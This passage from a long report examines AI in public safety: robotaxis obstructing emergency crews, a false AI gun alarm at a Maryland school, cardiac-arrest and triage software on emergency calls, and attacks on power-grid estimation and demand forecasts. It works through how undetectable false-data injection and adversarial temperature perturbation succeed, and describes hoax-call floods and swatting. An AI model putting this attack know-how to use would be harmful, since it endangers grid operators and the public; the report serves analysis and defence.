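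The evening tested Waymo's wider claim to be better prepared for emergencies, but not its blackout fix, since none of these accounts mention dark signals. Waymo did poorly. It had a representative in the room with city officials this time, yet the cars stayed where they were. In December Waymo had too few people to answer requests, while in July the cars were short of battery charge and too few tow trucks could get through.

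After July 4, Koopman told The New York Times, in a report that The Star reprinted, that these cars often fail to detect that they are in trouble and so never request help. That evening, one car with two passengers aboard had driven over a lit firework and kept going until it stalled at another junction. Too many requests jammed the system in December, but if Koopman is right, a car that makes fewer requests may also fail to make one when it needs help.

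Waymo answers such criticism by citing its crash record. It says its cars have 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which is a large benefit if the figure holds up. But crash statistics do not cover delays to emergency services, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

### The 30-second rule and what came after it

The city can do little about this itself because two state agencies, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), regulate driverless cars. The DMV can take strong action, as it did in November 2026 when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways over a separate problem with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

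California had passed a law on emergency contact before the blackout. The governor signed AB 1777 on September 27, 2024, according to *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024). *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) explains that the law lets police cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations and requires companies to respect emergency geofences, which are areas that officials close to their cars. From July 1, 2026, the law also requires a phone line on which first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in December was on hold for 53 minutes, more than 100 times that limit.

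The rule was three days old when the July 4 gridlock happened. Accounts of that evening do not include hold times, so it is unclear whether Waymo met the rule. Even a prompt answer may not be enough. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief, had told the supervisors in March that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even after a firefighter reaches them.

A newer state law, SB 1246, addresses that gap. It became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). Companies will have to send local technicians immediately after a crash or an official request, tell cities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure, and maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Until the law takes effect, they have no duty to help at the scene (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses,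 empowers cities*, 2026). Fines can reach $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). The ambulance delay in December might have met that threshold, but a five-minute delay to a fire engine would not.

An early draft of SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio does not account for how often cars need help. The objection is sound, because in the example above thirty workers could keep up with 25 requests a minute, whereas the draft ratio would require 267 for the same 800 cars. The final law comes closer to the real problem by referring to peak use, although communications capacity does not ensure that there are enough people to answer.

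Regulators would need the peak request rate to judge that, but companies have been reluctant to share even averages. Seven refused to tell Senator Ed Markey how often remote staff step in, according to his letter asking NHTSA to investigate (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026).

San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan proposed a fee to recover some of the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or triggers a false emergency report. In July the city attorney was still drafting it, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year.

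The federal agency NHTSA told developers in July that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced meetings with the companies by the end of that month and mentioned performance standards and safety guidance, both still in preparation. On July 28 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would require a 24-hour hotline and let officials digitally close emergency zones to driverless cars. Waymo supports the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Neither Mullin's bill nor Chan's fee is known to have advanced since July.

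## Public safety cameras: a false gun alarm in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, an AI system raised a gun alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. People checked the alarm and cancelled it within two minutes, but armed police still arrived seventeen minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos. Human review was quick here, unlike in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars blocked streets because people responded too slowly.

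### From a camera image to the police

The county's school district introduced the alarm system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023. It runs on security cameras the schools already had. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports over 7,000 cameras, while The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, cites a state investigator's count of 9,500.

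The software searches camera frames for people and the objects around them, and estimates how likely each object is to be a gun. It sends an alert when the estimate is above a set threshold. A lower threshold would catch more guns but also flag more phones, umbrellas and snacks.

Two groups of people then review the image. Omnilert's monitoring staff see it first and forward it to the district if they think it may show a gun (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

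The Maryland Center for School Safety surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems for its *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) and found four using AI on camera video. No detector in the study is fully accurate, so the center wants a person to verify every alert. Cameras also miss guns in bags or under coats.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. At 7:04 pm the software flagged something in Allen's hand and, according to a lawsuit the four boys later filed, gave it a 90 percent probability of being a firearm. Omnilert's reviewers agreed that it looked like a gun and forwarded the image within seconds.

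By 7:06 the district's head of school safety, one of its safety managers and a police department representative had looked at the alert and cancelled it. The district's check caught a mistake that Omnilert's own check had missed.

At 7:17 the school's principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The lawsuit says the principal sent a screenshot. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out the software's role and the cancellation.

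*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the lawsuit's account of the police response. At least six police cars arrived, and eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four boys, who are Black, to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. After the officers found no weapon, one said, "It's the Omnilert."

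### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the false alarm and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after talking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

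Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The Maryland Center for School Safety describes sending alerts to several people as a form of redundancy. This helps if the usual reviewer is away from the phone, but each extra recipient is also another person who can miss a cancellation and call for help. A single missed cancellation brought armed officers to Kenwood. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If a typical alert goes to fifteen people, 2,000 alerts would create 30,000 chances to miss a cancellation.

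The staff may also have been unsure of the rules. A district spokesperson first told The Banner that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that principals should work directly with the central security office. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not confirm this because they received no attendance records.

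According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025), Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that the system had worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the claim is harder to defend if the alert messages count as part of the system, because their format helped to hide the cancellation.

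Charles County, Maryland, also uses Omnilert but sends its alerts only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. That seems unlikely for a detector of this kind, and Stoddard may have meant that no false alert had reached the police. Sending alerts only to the security team would still have prevented what happened at Kenwood, because the principal would have had no alert to pass on.

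### The finding on bias

Complaints to the inspector general alleged that the software singled out students of color, but the investigators found no evidence of bias. They said that the software analyzes objects and does not use race or gender, and that the position and angle of Allen's hand around an item held near the hip triggered the alert. Omnilert's explanation also included the lighting and the bag's coloration.

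Software that does not use race as an input can still make more mistakes with dark skin if, for example, it has more trouble telling a dark object from a dark hand. Investigators could test for this by comparing how often the system wrongly flags students of different races holding the same objects under the same lights. The press accounts of the investigation describe no such comparison, so the finding is weaker than a measured result.

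Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, still believes that race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. An audit of the software could not answer that question, because a person decided to report the cancelled alert.

### What the district changed

Eight days after the incident, the district promised to include reminders about the alert procedure in its annual safety training. The inspector general recommended that the district also reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train senior staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* quotes the district's promise to adopt the recommendations and its statement that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

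Training may not help principals much, because each of them sees so few alerts. Thousands of alerts reached the district in two years, so a cautious guess is about 1,000 a year. Across the district's 165 schools, that is about six a year for each principal, almost all of them false. The central safety staff see about six every school day, so they get far more practice.

The app might fix the display problem, but a screenshot of the app would still show only what was on the screen at that moment. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes a more direct remedy. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, a dispatcher with that information could have stopped the response at 7:17, regardless of what the principal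 had read.

On the evening of Friday, November 7, 2025, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Police searched the building while staff moved students elsewhere, and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The AI Incident Database's *Parkville High School* page gives the date. If the district followed its own procedure, a reviewer must have validated the alert. The human check would then have failed, and delivering cancellations more reliably would not fix that.

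The four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. They are seeking damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

### How many gun alarms can be right

False alarms are unavoidable on this scale, even with very good software. If each of 7,000 cameras runs for ten hours on 180 school days, together they produce 756 million minutes of video a year. Suppose a real gun is visible to one camera for one minute on ten occasions a year, and the detector catches nine of them. The base rate is then one minute in about 76 million. The positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are real, depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags a harmless minute.

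| Harmless minutes wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,560 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 756 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 76 | 11% |

The number of real guns is a guess, and doubling it would roughly double the percentages. Even so, a detector that raises one false alarm per million minutes produces about 84 false alarms for each real gun it detects.

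Results from Baltimore County suggest that the real system does worse than this before people filter its output. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had screened out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call. The 96 percent figure is less certain because it comes from an article that Newsweek produced with an AI assistant, while the Banner also reports the figure of under 1 percent.

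If the district received 1,000 alerts a year and these were 4 percent of all the objects the software flagged, it flagged 25,000 objects a year. That is one for every 30,000 minutes of video, about three times as many as in the worst row of the table.

The students conclude in their lawsuit that over 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. That figure is too high, because some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that were worth checking but did not warrant a police response. None of these figures include guns that the cameras missed.

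A score of 90 percent also should not have caused much alarm. Suppose half the images used to train the software showed guns. A score of 90 percent then means the image is nine times as typical of a gun as of a harmless object. If only one in 10,000 suspicious-looking objects in a school is a gun, an object with that score has about a one in 1,100 chance of being one. A principal who sees "90 percent" on a phone is unlikely to correct for how rare guns are.

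Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a different detector, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had agreed to help train the system.

### Whether a missed gun justifies the false alarms

Defenders of gun detection argue that schools should accept many false alarms because a missed gun can lead to deaths, while a false alarm causes a few unpleasant minutes. They can point to a district where an AI system identified six real firearms (Carder, 2026, *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*). Julian Jones, the county councilman who had asked for a review after Kenwood, said officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes.

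Most guns brought to schools are never fired there, and an early alert would not stop every shooting. Suppose one in 20 visible guns would be fired without an alert, and an alert would prevent one in four of those shootings. Schools would then need 80 correct alarms to prevent one shooting. With 84 false alarms for every correct one, police who answered every alarm would make 6,720 armed visits to harmless people for each shooting prevented. The risk that an officer shoots a frightened teenager on any one visit is small, but over thousands of visits it could cancel much of the benefit.

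If a person looks at each image first, the same false alarms take perhaps a minute of staff time each. The serious harm that could follow from missing a gun is therefore a good reason to set the software's threshold low and pay people to check the results. It does not justify sending officers before anyone has confirmed the alert, let alone after someone has cancelled it.

The detector can also miss a real gun, though defenders assume it would have found one. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old student. Omnilert was running at the time and gave no alert before the shots. The company said the gunman had not been close enough to the cameras, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). A survivor sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, arguing among other things that Omnilert had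 failed to warn schools about such limits. No court has ruled on these claims.

One missed shooting and six detected guns are too few cases to show how well such systems work. Seven school systems surveyed by the Maryland Center for School Safety said weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some described a strong deterrent effect. But their answers covered metal detectors as well as cameras, and the agency concluded that no definitive research shows that such systems reduce incidents. The same schools also asked for working door locks and better radios, which would help in many other emergencies.

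### Fooling the detector, and misusing the records

Someone could cause a false alarm on purpose without breaking into a computer. Anyone can hold up a toy gun in front of a school camera, and the district has warned people not to bring lookalikes. The lawsuit alleges that a screenshot set off the police response at Kenwood. If so, a forged screenshot might do the same without going through the cameras or reviewers, provided that the officer who received it trusted the sender. A dispatcher who checked every alert against the system's own record would catch both forgeries and honest mistakes.

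Many weapon detectors also need an internet connection for remote monitoring and updates, which gives outsiders a possible way into a school's network. Some Maryland school systems hesitate to allow this connection. They also told the Maryland Center for School Safety that they were concerned about how vendors store and protect sensitive data.

Police cameras that read number plates collect much larger stores of such data. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page on *Umemoto v. Westchester County Police Department*, a lawsuit filed on June 9, 2026, police in Westchester County, New York, keep hundreds of millions of vehicle records for at least two years and give access to more than 50 outside agencies, including the federal immigration agency ICE. The plaintiffs say that no elected body authorized the system and that it lacks meaningful safeguards. Their complaint is about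 deliberate sharing, not hacking, but sharing also increases the risk of a breach, because a stolen password or a dishonest employee at any of those agencies might be enough to expose the records.

A number-plate database can harm people even when every entry is correct, unlike a gun detector, which harms them when it is wrong. A stalker may use a record of where a car was each night to find a former partner's new home, or an employer may use one to learn which clinic a worker visits. The harm may come years after the camera took the picture, and the driver may never learn how the other person found out. Nobody can cancel a copied record the way the Kenwood reviewers cancelled the alert, and more accurate cameras make the records more useful to people who misuse them.

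Limits on who can search the records, logs of who searched them, and early deletion would help with this, but human review of each reading would not. If Westchester kept its records for 30 days instead of two years, an intruder would find about one twenty-fourth as many.

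## Emergency calls: AI that listens for cardiac arrest

Guns are so rare on school cameras that almost every alarm about one is false. Cardiac arrest is also rare, at about seven in every thousand emergency calls in Copenhagen, but software that listens to these calls can use the caller's description of what is happening. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested whether such software could help its staff recognize more arrests. The software recognized more arrests than the staff did, but showing staff its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognized.

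### How the software works

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient needs chest compressions (CPR) within minutes. The dispatcher handling the call can talk a bystander through CPR, but only after working out what is wrong. This can be hard because callers are frightened and may mistake gasping, which can continue after the heart stops, for breathing. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, reports that up to 25 percent of arrests outside hospital go unrecognized in the first call.

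*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the two parts of the Copenhagen software. A neural network turns the audio into text, and a classifier uses the text to estimate the probability that the call is about a cardiac arrest. The classifier updates this estimate every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert gives no reasons, so the dispatcher can't tell whether the software picked up an important phrase or transcribed one wrongly.

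### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial on calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the alert was randomly either shown to the dispatcher or, in the control group, recorded but hidden. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

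The researchers randomized 5,242 calls and then excluded most of them, mainly because the national registry showed no cardiac arrest. Other reasons included someone starting CPR before calling. That left 654 calls about real cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
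| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests that had begun before an ambulance crew arrived. The software recognized 85.0 percent of these, and the dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent. It also wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the other calls, compared with 0.4 percent for the dispatchers. Because arrests were so rare, only 17.8 percent of the calls the software flagged were real arrests (its positive predictive value), compared with 55.8 percent of those the dispatchers flagged.

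### Why a better detector did not help

The trial's design partly explains this. It included only calls in which the software had already detected an arrest, and these were probably easier than average, since dispatchers who saw no alert still recognized 90.5 percent of them. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but recognition could rise by at most 9.5 points. Their counts give a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the alerts of two points worse to seven points better. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

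The dispatchers also made little use of the alerts. They missed 22 arrests even though an alert was on the screen. When they recognized an arrest, they did so on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared. In the control group, where the alerts were hidden, the gap was 22 seconds, so seeing the alert saved about two seconds.

Their caution is understandable, since four alerts in five were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests but sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent. That is about 28 extra ambulance runs for each extra arrest recognized, and recognizing an arrest does not guarantee survival. A service with spare ambulances might accept this, but one that is short of them could leave other patients waiting.

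Dispatchers may have lost more chances to help after recognizing an arrest than by missing one. In the group with visible alerts, they missed 22 of 318 arrests. They recognized the other 296 but began CPR instructions in only 206, which left 90 calls without them. Some of those 90 callers may have been unable to help, and in 17 of the 318 calls the caller could not reach the patient. Still, a tool that helped dispatchers get hesitant callers to start compressions might do more good than a more sensitive detector.

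The software missed about 166 of the 1,110 arrests, and a dispatcher used to its alerts might take the lack of one as reassurance. The trial could not measure this possible harm because it included only calls that had triggered an alert. The effect was probably weak in Copenhagen, where the system hid half the alerts and undersized servers left a quarter of all calls unprocessed, so dispatchers had little reason to find a missing alert reassuring. They would be more tempted to do so if the system were more reliable and showed every alert.

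These figures describe software from 2018, and speech recognition has improved a lot since. A current system would probably mishear less, and it could show the words that triggered an alert. Dispatchers might also trust a more accurate system more. But the Copenhagen software performed as well in the trial as it had on old recordings, and that wasn't enough. A buyer today would need evidence of what dispatchers do with the alerts. The 2025 review mentioned above still cites an analysis of 108,607 recorded Copenhagen calls as evidence of the technology's potential, but recordings can't show how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

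### Seattle's AI prompts and the nurse line

Michael Sayre, who co-authored the trial, is also medical director of the Seattle Fire Department, which handles the city's emergency medical calls. In 2019 the department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, the Danish company whose software the Copenhagen research had tested. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, reports that Corti had earlier listened to Seattle calls to test how well it detected cardiac arrest. The department at first used the AI only to check completed calls, for example to see if dispatchers had asked the right questions.

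The live prompts that began in December 2023 have a different purpose. Corti's software listens to all the department's medical calls and suggests which callers the dispatcher should transfer to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The nurse can give advice, arrange a video consultation or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance to somebody who did not need one, whereas a false prompt in Seattle could delay an ambulance for somebody who does. The delay can be long. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the nurse line, and since 2022 its contract has exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from the city's time limits. That year, before the AI prompts began, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and later died without receiving care, according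 to her estate's lawsuit. AMR settled the suit in summer 2026.

Corti claimed in 2024 that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50 percent, which the department later corrected to 32 percent. Neither figure shows whether callers were better off. Dispatchers may previously have sent ambulances to many people who needed only advice, or the prompts may now be diverting people who need an ambulance. To find out which, the city would have to follow up on transferred callers to find out how many were seriously ill and how long they waited, but it does not track the waits.

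Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but said in 2025 that they had not. Sayre still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. That seems premature, because the department told Beekman it had no figures on outcomes.

### The 2019 warning and the department's reply

The department used the live prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. A city technology officer had warned in a 2019 memo that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times story. The officer's recommendations included a plan to share details with the public, but the department seems to have done little about it. The memo listed accents, disabilities and race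 as possible sources of bias, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

Accents are a concern because the software may mishear a caller's description of chest pain. The symptom would then be missing from the text, and the classifier might judge the call minor. Bender and Muldowney, writing in the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* in June 2026, pointed out that speech processing works unevenly across accents, ages and disabilities. None of this proves that Seattle's prompts are biased. As with the gun detector, finding out would require comparing error rates between groups, in this case groups of callers.

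Fire officials have replied mainly that people remain in charge. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti said its software supports clinical judgment and does not override it, and that it may not use Seattle's data to train models for other customers. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reported that Fire Chief Harold Scoggins repeated the point about dispatchers at a city council committee hearing in September.

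Dispatchers' freedom to ignore a prompt is valuable, but it does not ensure good decisions. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers disregarded correct alerts as well as false ones. In Seattle, a dispatcher who wrongly accepts a prompt may never find out, because the caller has left the city's system. Copenhagen's researchers could count both kinds of mistake because they linked each call to a national registry.

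Officials told the September hearing that the University of Washington was evaluating the program but did not immediately give details. Sayre also works at the university, so it matters who does the evaluation and whether they publish it. FireRescue1 reported in November that experts wanted the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation was complete.

The department has been more open about a newer Corti product, which transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* describes a trial of at least six months, starting in August 2026. Paramedics tell patients about the software, leave it off if a patient objects, and check the transcript before copying anything into the medical record. Callers to 911 had no such notice or choice, although a wrong prompt could affect whether a paramedic comes promptly. The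 city's surveillance ordinance requires reviews of some technologies, but by June the city had not assessed the call system under that ordinance. European law, by comparison, treats emergency call triage as a high-risk use of AI.

### How far AI has spread in American call centres

In December 2026, a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals reported that 42 percent of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey 2026, *Survey*). The share using AI on calls must be smaller, because "evaluating" could mean only talking to vendors. Respondents wanted to begin with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human staff.

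In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, an AI system has helped process hundreds of thousands of non-emergency calls, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. People still answer every 911 call there, but a second tool, Cora, listens in and can log addresses and suggest questions for the dispatcher to ask, suited to the emergency. The head of Aurelian, which makes both tools, told KIRO 7 that about 15 states and 40 percent of departments in Washington state had the non-emergency system. New Orleans uses AI on some emergency calls to screen out duplicate reports of the same crash when its staff are busy.

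These uses carry quite different risks:

| Use | A harmful error | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alert | No alert during a real arrest | The dispatcher, by asking the usual questions |
| Nurse-line prompt | Diverting a seriously ill caller | The dispatcher or the nurse |
| Non-emergency agent | Failing to recognize an emergency | The caller, by hanging up and dialling 911 |
| Duplicate crash screening | Mistaking a second crash for the first | The caller, by insisting or calling again |
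| Translation | Changing a symptom or an address | A bilingual dispatcher or interpreter |

The label "routine" is therefore a poor guide to a task's risk. A dispatcher can correct a bad transcript by listening to an English-speaking caller, but usually can't check a translation from a language they don't speak. Screening out duplicate calls saves the most time after a large crash, when dozens of drivers report the same thing, but nobody is free then to review what the software screened out. A caller with new information, such as a person trapped in a second car, needs a quick way to get past the screening.

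### Hoax calls, ransomware and a faulty update

An emergency line has to accept calls from strangers, so anyone with a phone can reach its staff and any AI listening in. In October 2016, a web link posted by an Arizona teenager made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly. Police in the city of Surprise received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. If each took one minute to check, five call-takers would be busy for at least 20 minutes while real callers waited. AI voices could make such a flood worse by keeping call-takers in conversation for longer.

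Screening software might handle some of these calls, but it would also give the attacker a new target. The attacker could phone in dozens of false reports of a crash at one junction, so that the software treated a genuine call from there as another duplicate. This would require only a plausible story and enough phone lines, with no access to the centre's computers.

A single false report can be more dangerous than a flood of calls. In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles phoned Wichita, Kansas, pretending to have shot someone and to be holding hostages at a house there. Police went to the address and shot dead Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the call. In 2023, Vice reported on a service that sold such hoaxes, known as swatting, using a computer-generated voice. Because 911 connects callers to their local centre, distant hoaxers often ring a non-emergency number instead. An AI agent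 answering that line may receive the false report first, and it should pass on the caller's number and the call's route along with what the caller said.

Call centres' computers can also fail. In March 2018, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays, took down part of Baltimore's dispatch system for about 17 hours. Staff kept answering calls but had to pass details to dispatchers by hand. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted 911 service in several states, including Alaska. Either event could also have disabled an AI tool.

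Copenhagen's dispatchers could manage without their AI. It was out of action for a quarter of the calls during the trial, and they handled those calls as they always had. A centre that has given its non-emergency calls to an AI agent, and cut staff as a result, would cope less well if the agent failed, because all those calls would return at once to too few staff to answer them.

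## Electricity networks: false readings and false forecasts

An electricity network has to supply power the moment customers switch something on, whereas a busy emergency line can make callers wait. The network's operator therefore plans from forecasts of demand and estimates of conditions on the lines. An attacker who distorts either one could cause the operator to make a bad decision without tampering with a power station.

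### How an operator keeps supply equal to demand

The day before, the operator uses an hourly forecast of demand to decide which power stations should run (unit commitment), because a large one can take hours to start. On the day, it divides the actual demand among the running stations at the lowest cost (economic dispatch). Small mismatches remain, and if demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic controls then raise output by using spare capacity on stations that are already running (spinning reserve).

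The energy sector has so far used AI mostly for forecasting, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A neural network can predict demand from past demand, the time and the weather forecast. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also uses machine-learning models to forecast how much charge remains in batteries and how much power large flexible customers will draw, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Researchers are training other software to control batteries and solar equipment directly.

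### False readings that pass the check

Operators can't measure everything, and meter readings contain errors, so operators use a calculation called state estimation to combine the available readings into one estimate of the voltages and power flows across the network. They can then use this estimate to simulate the loss of a line or a power station and see whether the rest of the network would cope.

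Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could falsify the picture without triggering the usual check for bad readings. They used a standard simplified model:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities, and *e* is the meters' errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong.

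Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount *c*, and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. These additions are exactly what the meters would show if the network had really changed by *c*, so the best-fitting estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

It is the same as before the attack, so a stricter threshold would not help.

In an invented example, a substation feeds two lines, with a meter on each line and a third for the total. The meters read 50, 30 and 83 megawatts, which is slightly inconsistent because the two lines add up to 80. The best fit puts 51 megawatts on line 1 and 31 on line 2. Each reading is then off by 1 megawatt, and the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1.7, below the alarm threshold of 5.

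| | Line 1 meter | Line 2 meter | Total meter | Estimated flows | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 30 | 83 | 51 and 31 | 1.7 |
| One altered reading | 20 | 30 | 83 | 31 and 41 | 19.1 |
| Two altered readings | 20 | 60 | 83 | 21 and 61 | 1.7 |

Altering one reading sets off the alarm, but altering two by opposite amounts does not, even though the third meter has not been tampered with. The operator then believes that line 2 is busy and line 1 nearly idle, and may shift 20 megawatts from line 2 to line 1. Line 1 is really carrying about 51 megawatts, so the shift would raise its load to about 71 and overload it if its safe limit is 60.

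The operator could prevent this by securing the total meter and either line meter, since those two readings determine both flows. On a real network, the operator must secure at least as many meters as there are unknowns to block every hidden attack. An attacker may need to alter far fewer. In simulations of a standard test network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually falsify a chosen quantity by altering just ten, because each unknown mainly affects the meters near it.

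To carry out this attack, however, the attacker must know *H*, which means knowing the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and operators don't usually publish these. They must also alter the right meters or intercept their readings on the way to the control centre. The proof uses a linear approximation, so the same additions may leave a larger residual in an estimator that uses the full, nonlinear equations.

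In a proposed defence called "moving target defence", the operator keeps slightly changing the network's electrical properties, which changes *H* and makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. *ROAM* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to run such a defence on simulated networks. One measure of the defence's performance became 2.6 times worse on the smallest network when the attacker had also learned to adapt, so results against a fixed attacker can be too optimistic.

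### A demand forecast misled by four degrees

An attacker who targets the demand forecast may not need access to the grid's meters at all. Utilities often get their temperature forecasts over the internet from an outside service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, altered only those temperatures. (They are a different team from the one that attacked the I-SIG traffic signals.)

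The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss demand data from January 2015 to May 2017, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. The attacker knew which kind of network the forecaster used but not its parameters. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute model on the same historical data, found the temperature changes that misled it most, and fed the altered temperatures to the real forecaster. In the other, the attacker queried the real forecaster, moving each temperature slightly up and down to see how the forecast changed. Neither attack could change a temperature by more than 4°F (about 2°C).

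| Type of neural network | Average error, true temperatures | Error, substitute attack | Error, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
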